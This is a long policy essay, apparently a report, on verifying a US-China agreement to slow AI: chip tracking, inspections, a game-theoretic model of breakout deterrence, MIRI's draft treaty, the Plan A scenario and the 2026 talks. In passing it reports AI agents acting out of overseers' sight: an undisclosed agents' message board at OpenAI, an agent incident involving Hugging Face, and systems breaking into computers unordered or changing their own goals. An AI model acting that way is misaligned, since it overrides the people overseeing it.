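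In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that at the end of November Nvidia said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

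Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version of the Act that a House committee passed in March would accept either signals from the chip or periodic on-site audits, and would give the government up to a year to impose a requirement. A blogger, Laiba Rehman (2026), objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text does not require audits to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

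The Act is meant to catch smugglers. It would let Washington see where American chips went after export, but would give Beijing no information about chips in the United States. An agreement would require both countries to fit the same mechanism to chips within their own borders and share the results with each other or a third party.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can report things that no sensor can detect, such as a secret research team that uses few chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94 per cent. Real chances are not independent, because a government would choose loyal people for secret work and watch them closely.

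A formal interview programme could start quickly, since it needs no new technology. The rival government would have to let its developers' staff meet foreign officials regularly and in private, and answer a narrow list of agreed questions, which would limit how much the interviews revealed. Verifiers could also interview staff who had no wish to report anything, and compare their answers.

Automation makes a report from staff less likely. If AI did enough of the research that 20 people could run a secret project, the same 1 per cent chance of each person reporting it would give only an 18 per cent chance of any report. Staff also cannot report what they don't know about, and OpenAI's staff did not know about their agents' message board.

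### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications, follow the chip trade and study satellite images without cooperation from the rival or the companies that make its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every known data centre that used more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller sites in the sample. That was one study using public images, and governments can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

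A satellite may show that a data centre exists, but learning what it is for requires a source inside. Spying can also expose secrets unrelated to an agreement. A government that accuses its rival on the basis of intelligence may be unable to share its evidence without revealing its sources.

IFP expects that if governments make a deal before the newer tools are ready, intelligence agencies will have to do much of the checking. That seems likely, since barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by what IFP calls optimistic measures. IFP wants the US government and industry to set up a consortium to build test clusters, hold competitions in which teams try to defeat one another's safeguards, and construct a pilot data centre with all the tools installed. It estimates that an ideal prototyping cluster would cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than companies spend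 on AI.

### With and without the rival's consent

Half of these tools are useless against a rival that has not agreed to be checked. They are ranked below by how much a verifier could learn from each if it had to start now.

| Tool | Who must cooperate | Readiness in late 2026 | Rank if the rival has agreed | Rank if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | The rival government and its data centres | Usable at once | 1 | Unavailable |
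| Intelligence | Nobody | In use | 2 | 1 |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The rival government and its developers | Usable at once, effect unclear | 3 | 3 (only people who come forward) |
| Attached devices | The data centres | Tests on single chips, designs | 4 | Unavailable |
| Location checks | The chip makers | First use beginning | 5 | 2 (only chips bought from abroad) |
| Features built into chips | Designers, manufacturers and data centres | Early versions, not secure enough | 6 | Unavailable |

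Under an agreement, inspections rank first because inspectors answer two of the four questions immediately and can settle the third by keeping chips switched off. Intelligence ranks second because it is needed to find sites the rival has not declared. Attached devices could move up to second place within a few years if larger tests go as well as Kimpson's.

Even without an agreement to verify, a leader that slows down needs to know how quickly its rival is catching up. Intelligence agencies can estimate the rival's compute from its large data centres, and anyone can test the models it releases. The leader would learn much less about the rival's secret models, so it would have to stop slowing down earlier than the released models alone would justify.

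### Enough to reassure, too much to reveal

Even a rival that means to comply may refuse inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger the state that provides it. An agreement needs checks that reveal enough to reassure one side without making the other less safe, and sometimes no such checks exist.

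The Cold War cases fit this argument well. Satellites could count missile silos without revealing much that would help in an attack, so both sides accepted them. Counting the warheads inside a missile would have required inspectors, whom the Soviets would not accept. SALT I did not limit MIRVs.

Inspecting AI is more like inspecting warheads than missiles, because the best proof of what a data centre is doing is the code, data and weights inside it, which are also the things most worth stealing. Unlike a missile, a model could be stolen during an inspection by copying its weights.

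The leader has more technology to lose through inspections. If they helped the follower in Gan's earlier example copy 10 per cent faster, its twelve-month catch-up time would shrink by a little over half a month. Theft of the model weights would cut it to zero. American companies are wary even of American evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI had still not given them the full access they had promised.

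China would have different reasons for caution, because an accurate count would reveal how many smuggled chips its developers had, and Washington might respond by tightening export controls. Chinese developers would have little reason to declare chips that the United States could then try to cut off. The two governments would probably have to settle in advance that declaring chips under an agreement would not lead to penalties.

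Several of the newer tools are meant to avoid this trade-off. The network tap gives the verifier only hashes. A secure facility can accept a great deal of data and release only a "yes" or "no". IFP also suggests using a trusted AI system as an inspector, which would examine secret files, give a minimal answer and then have its memory wiped. These tools expose less than a human inspector with a developer's password would. But they leave the verifier with little information for interpreting an ambiguous answer, and neither government would yet have much reason to trust them.

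### How much checking is enough

A verifier needs to make cheating a bad bet, which it can do without catching every violation. Gan calculates how much checking that takes, using a model in which two countries have agreed to pause and either can attempt a breakout, or secret advance. The response window *w* is the number of months the other country has to detect and answer the breakout before losing its position.

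Gan gives each country *C* = 2.5 if both keep the agreement, *R* = 1.0 if both race, and *T* = 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time. A country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. Checks produce findings at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of detecting a breakout within the window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). If the other country detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own development and both get *R*.

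Complying is at least as good as cheating when

*C* ≥ (1 − exp(−*mw*))*R* + exp(−*mw*)*T*

or, rearranged,

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

With Gan's numbers the logarithm is 0.383. Checking also costs money, which Gan sets at 27 times *m* for each country. A country will join only if this is less than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* must be below 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if the checking needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from the agreement.

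At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and the required rate is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That rate gives a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breakout in time. This is enough because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over complying, while one that is caught loses 1.5.

This provides only weak safety. A rival that cheats anyway, perhaps because it thinks it can outwit the inspectors, has a 68 per cent chance of success. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, a government would need 0.19 findings a month, which would cost 5.2, more than three times the whole gain from cooperating.

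The minimum rate might give little protection against the hidden clusters. At 0.032 findings a month, verifiers would have a 26 per cent chance of finding the 10,000 chips before they completed the 290-day run, and a 3 per cent chance of finding the 100,000 chips within 29 days. A larger site should be easier to find, but verifiers would have to find it at about ten times the rate to make the chances equal.

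### Why an agreement runs out of time

The critical window, the shortest at which the agreement can hold, is 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. A twelve-month window leaves a comfortable margin at first. But Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so compute doubles every six months. A country that broke the agreement later would have more chips and need less time to pass the leader's frozen models. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

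| Months since the pause began | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough checking. The window falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that the agreement cannot hold. It can fail without any visible change, such as the release of a better model or a broken rule. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would fail after 10.9 months.

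The price of checking and the speed of the response move that date a great deal:

| Cost of checking | Response takes no time | Response takes one month | Response takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never holds | Never holds | Never holds |

In the first case the agreement still holds at month 31.8, because too little of the 36-month pause in Gan's example remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If checking costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start, because deterrence needs a critical window of 13.8 months and only 12 are available.

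Gan counts only the resources that checking uses and leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that checking exposes secrets. If both governments considered that exposure as great a burden as the checking itself, the total burden would double and they would not reach an agreement. A device that reported only hashes would help by exposing less, even if running it took at least as many resources as a team of inspectors.

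The parties could also make cooperation worth more by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and checking that it does. Gan estimates that the agreement could then last until month 25.5. That benefit would disappear if checking cost over 27 per cent more.

Checking deters a breakout only if the rival believes the other country would restart its own development. In the baseline, racing is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6, so a country that detects a breakout has a reason to answer it. But when Gan uses the much higher risks from the scenario behind the catch-up figures, where a race brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than join it. A country this afraid of AI cannot at first deter a breakout by threatening to race, however closely it checks its rival. After about six months of safety research,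 a race becomes less dangerous and the threat becomes believable, but time still runs out at month 10.4.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of checking for illustration, and nobody knows what a finding would cost, so the months in these tables are not forecasts. The response window shrinks as compute grows regardless of those choices.

### When the two sides are nearly equal

The long window in Gan's baseline depends on the follower making most of its progress by copying. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much checking, or 0.087 findings a month, which is more than either country would pay for.

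The estimates of China's compute therefore matter for verification too. At IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the agreement would last about eight months. At 3.5 to 1, it would last less than three months, if it could start at all. If checks cost half as much, an agreement with a follower that had equal compute could begin, but by Gan's formula it would fail after about five months.

Countries with equal capability and compute have no lead to use as a buffer, and whichever breaks out is immediately ahead. Gan then asks how large a secret advance must be to be decisive. If a decisive advance took the equivalent of six months' progress at full speed, no agreement would hold at the baseline cost. If it took twelve, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

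The follower also has to worry about the leader. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader, but the leader's chips also multiply during the pause. If a leader's breakout became decisive after the equivalent of 12 months' progress, the follower's time to respond would run out first, again at month 12.4. A verification system that monitored only the follower would therefore fail even if the follower did not intend to cheat.

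Limiting the rival's chips and copying before an agreement would lengthen the leader's response window, but could make the rival less willing to sign. A compute limit that bound both countries might be easier to accept. Baker and colleagues mention rules on chip manufacturing as a costly way to keep verification workable for longer. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only as compute grows, so such rules would make it shrink more slowly and a complete freeze on compute would stop it shrinking. Both countries would then have to let inspectors into their chip factories as well as their data centres.

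## Two draft agreements and the talks under way

An agreement to slow AI has to set out what its members may not do and what happens to a country that does it anyway. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI wrote a full draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence by ten years. The two governments have begun talks, which so far cover much less than either document.

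### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a coalition led by the United States and China, which would also monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek used about four times the proposed limit to train R1, and OpenAI used about five times the limit for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

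The coalition would search for the world's existing AI chips and track each new one from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden chips, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The largest unmonitored cluster allowed could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but not realistically a banned one.

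That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 67 days on the same 16 chips could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the checks. The main concern is sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might get little warning of another such discovery.

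Because this research can be done with few chips, inspectors would have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. Developers of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue their work.

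People could also go on using existing models, so the United States would keep its better models while China could not train equally good ones. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze of that kind in 1964. But the United States would lose something too, because an advantage in chips is much less useful if nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the draft.

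They acknowledge its other weaknesses. Neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a deal. Inspections might expose secrets. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If the chips and the supply chain were scrapped, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. An authoritarian government could also misuse the powers to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think leaving superintelligence to one company would concentrate power far more.

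As they explain, limits on training are enough only while nobody has a model that can substantially automate AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people run models, which is more intrusive. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research, so an agreement signed now might need the more intrusive controls from the start.

### Plan A: ten more years

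The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. They reach a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country declares its compute and admits auditors to its sites.

The MIRI draft tries to stop progress in both compute and algorithms, while Plan A lets compute grow and holds back algorithms. When the group announced the scenario on LessWrong, one reader warned that if somebody did find a much better algorithm, there would be far more chips to run it on than if governments had restricted chips and left algorithms alone.

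Plan A also requires researchers to make their ideas public. A second reader attacked this, arguing that researchers who talk freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which no control on data centres would help. The reader added that most progress in AI has come from people giving their discoveries away, including the paper that introduced the transformer. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

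Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, answered that secrecy in Washington would lead Beijing to spend more on its own research, a reply the critic had anticipated. In the discussion, one of the scenario's writers added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims.

Another participant asked what would happen if both governments, but nobody else, knew how to build superintelligence cheaply. Either could then run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if each feared the technology enough to hold back without being watched. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay.

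The disagreement is partly about where discoveries come from. If most improvements in algorithms depend on large experiments, as a defender of Plan A claimed in the same discussion, auditors who watch the big data centres will see most of the research that matters, and publishing it does limited harm. If a small team could find a new approach using a few chips, the MIRI draft's research ban is the better protection, even though it restricts scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues do not claim to know that such an approach exists, but they want the ban because an agreement that relied on counting chips would fail if someone found one.

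Plan A includes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which is a much longer halt. One of the scenario's writers said it "might even be better than Plan A". A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and worked on the scenario, preferred either Plan S or a version that tightly restricts chip supply but allows some progress in algorithms. The staff member thought that version could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

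### When somebody keeps building

The MIRI draft relies on inspections, interviews and spying to detect members that cheat in secret. A country that openly refuses to join, or leaves, would face a ban on imports of AI chips and chip-making equipment, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its AI project. Countries that joined would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

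Scher and colleagues think a refusal by a third country would matter fairly soon. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, a little less than the seven to nine months that the earlier calculations suggest. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

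The penalties look credible against such a developer. The United States and China could together cut off most countries' supply of chips, and a smaller state could do little to threaten them in return. The penalties are much weaker if one of the two founders is the violator. Neither could sanction or sabotage the other without running the risks that made Mutual Assured AI Malfunction so doubtful, and a council they run together could not easily force either to comply. The one improvement over that scheme is that both would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation.

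Plan A relies on audits and open research, and the main penalty for cheating seems to be that the race resumes. The reader who defended it on LessWrong says its writers expect the deal to collapse eventually, so they favour slowing down only as far as it lets safety research pull ahead of other AI research.

Open research limits what a cheating country can hide, since the other side knows most of the same ideas. But a secret project could read everything its rival published while keeping its own findings private. Openness also keeps the two countries close in ability, because the follower learns whatever the leader learns. In Gan's calculations, an agreement is hardest when the two are close, since neither has a lead to protect it while it responds to cheating.

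Growth in compute makes this worse. In Gan's baseline, an agreement to pause cannot hold after about 19 months, because each country's new chips shorten the time a breakout takes. Plan A needs a deal that lasts from 2029 to 2040. Gan's figures are illustrative, and auditors who already know every large site might do much better than the model assumes. Still, the Lightcone proposal to restrict chips addresses the problem more directly, since the response window would shrink more slowly if countries added fewer chips.

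| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | A deal in 2029, a pause in 2035, a restart in 2040 |
| Compute | No training above 10²⁴ operations; large groups of chips only in monitored sites | Keeps growing; each side declares it and admits auditors |
| Research | Ban on work that advances general AI | Public, with brakes on better algorithms |
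| A member that cheats | Inspections, interviews and spying, then sanctions or disruption | Audits and open research, then a return to the race |
| A country that stays out | No chips, sanctions, and disruption as a last resort | The deal depends mainly on the United States and China |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but reached no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

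Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up two bodies to manage trade and investment. AI became a regular subject of the talks only in September. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first AI dialogue that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Officials had already met in Geneva, but the ministry presumably called this the first AI dialogue because it was the first within the trade talks.

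Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents made the dialogue permanent. The White House summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to meet again by November. China's announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same results. Trump still said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

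Before the next meeting, 玉渊谭天, a social-media account run by Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the September talks had been too short for details. It drew on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It said the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Then they had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if one of them failed to report.

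The Straits Times reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should also prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in writing. China's account of the meeting mentions guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, but no specific military limits.

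The second round of the AI dialogue was due the same month. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November, and Gilad Abiri still expected the round in November in a Caixin commentary published on the 24th, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither side seems to have published a result since, so the round may have taken place quietly or been delayed. Trump and Xi could next take the matter up at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

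### What the talks limit

| Date | What the two sides agreed | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing | Nothing |
| November 2024 | People decide on any use of nuclear weapons | One military use of AI |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nothing |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | People take part in major military operations (Bessent's account) | Military uses, in terms nobody has defined |

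None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The two military understandings are restraint in Patell and Guest's sense, which concerns how a state uses AI.

Even as promises about use, they are hard to assess. Centrum.cz asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor the rule. Checking it would be difficult anyway, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look the same as one that does not.

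The incident channel could do more for restraint, although it restricts nobody. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in September 1971, eight months before SALT I, when each promised to notify the other of nuclear accidents that might start a war. Both kept building missiles, but such a notice can stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. That mistake is a real danger if an AI system breaks into foreign computers without being ordered to.

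The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the details of reporting matter, because early accounts put the number of agents far too low. A government that reported the incident within a day would have given its rival badly wrong information, but waiting until the information was accurate would have made the report too late. Governments also depend on what companies tell them, and companies may not know everything their own agents do.

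A shared record of AI incidents might still affect whether states race or hold back. In the RAND model, a state prefers mutual restraint once it thinks the harm from racing is large enough. Reports from both sides of AI systems escaping control would be better evidence of that harm than warnings from American chief executives, which Chinese readers have reason to distrust. But both governments would have to report honestly, and each has a motive to hide a failure that reveals a new capability or weak security.

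Including the AI dialogue in the trade talks also has mixed effects. Linking SALT to Berlin and a summit gave Nixon and Kissinger something to trade. He Lifeng and Bessent can likewise trade across subjects, and Beijing's main demand, relief from export controls, is a trade question. But trade disputes can also harm the AI dialogue. The United States announced its new limits on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips among the disputes the meeting left unresolved. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

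Trump has left little room for anything stronger. In Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. A day later he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but repeated that whoever wins the technology wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is a fair description of the American position so far.

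### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should not want more than this. They call arms control for AI a disastrous mistake because of the nature of the technology, the likelihood of cheating and the motives of the country that is behind.

AI is a general-purpose technology, so a limit on it reaches far beyond weapons. The INF Treaty took nothing from civilians, who had no use for Pershing missiles. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would stop companies from training successors to models that millions of people already use. The MIRI draft would limit the harm by allowing narrow systems and existing models, but Scher and colleagues admit that industry and financial markets would still suffer. Harm to civilian uses is a strong objection to their draft, but a weaker one to a limit on only the most dangerous kind of research, such as Amodei's proposed speed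 limit on recursive self-improvement. Governments would find that narrower limit harder to check, however.

The history of arms control gives some support to the fear of cheating. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, and chips are easier to hide than a radar. An American violation would also be more likely to become public than a Chinese one, because employees of American labs sign public letters and talk to reporters. A treaty with poor checks could therefore bind the United States more tightly than China. Supporters of an agreement can answer that inspections need only make cheating not worth the risk, but this requires quick checks and an injured party willing to restart its own development.

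The argument about motives is the easiest to test. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that Beijing wants arms control because a follower gains when only the leader slows down. If so, one would expect Chinese officials and experts to have welcomed the American calls for a slowdown, but they mostly opposed them. The Global Times, for example, attacked Amodei's September plan.

In early December, senior Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong opposed the latest appeals from Amodei and Altman to slow AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else and China should not hold its industry back unnecessarily. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thought the pace should depend on evidence and markets rather than on appeals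 from powerful people with interests of their own.

Their reaction fits a simple explanation, which is that a country that is behind expects a mutual slowdown to keep it there. The Global Times gives the same reason for refusing three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, calling them neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. A government that planned to cheat could also reject a slowdown at first to get better terms, so the reaction does not prove that Beijing would keep an agreement. Still, on this evidence, Dodge and Hochberg have less reason to fear that China will trap the United States in a mutual limit, and supporters of a limit have more reason to fear that China will not sign one.

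Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong forum, agreed with the Americans about the danger. Xue said recursive self-improvement was no longer theoretical and had already begun in the industry. Chinese and American specialists may therefore share a fear but disagree about pace. If so, more evidence of danger might bring them closer together, but more American chip restrictions probably would not.

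### Safety in parallel, and talking about pace

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes an alternative to arms control called "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own developers safer for its own reasons, and the two would compare methods without making binding commitments. Neither would have to trust the other's promises or admit inspectors, and neither could gain by cheating, because neither would have given anything up.

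The talks already lean this way. Bessent plans to exchange methods for testing models, and Abiri suggested in Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Aviation authorities share what they learn from crashes even when their countries' manufacturers compete.

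Gan's scenario gives this approach some support. If both countries eventually build superintelligence, sharing what the leader learns about safety during a twelve-month pause reduces the danger far more than the pause itself does, but the remaining risk is still very large.

Safety in parallel does not slow AI development. A leader that slowed down would be as exposed as before, because the follower could adopt every safety method offered and keep racing. Safety methods can also make AI more capable, since a developer gets more use out of a model that follows instructions reliably. The approach is more useful to a government that believes it can make frontier AI safe while developing it at full speed than to one that thinks safety work needs more time.

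The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, argues that the two governments should discuss pacing as well. Talks are easier than a treaty and commit neither side. They also take time, as SALT did, so if Washington waits until it wants a limit before asking Beijing what one might cover, the two countries could spend the response window negotiating. Scher and colleagues would also begin small, with confidence-building and transparency, and move to their full agreement as political support grew.

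Opponents can object that if American officials raise the idea of a slowdown, Beijing may conclude that the United States is losing its nerve, or may ask for relief from chip controls in exchange for talks. Trump's public position also makes a serious discussion unlikely for now. There is pressure in Congress to change it. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

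The most promising starting point may be a distinction Gao drew in Hong Kong. Gao opposed restricting AI development in general but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their own design limits or change their goals without permission. The November agenda included defining a serious loss of control, which is nearly the same question. If the two governments could agree on which systems Gao's description covers, they could limit those systems without either first conceding that AI as a whole should slow down. They would still need a way to check that limit.
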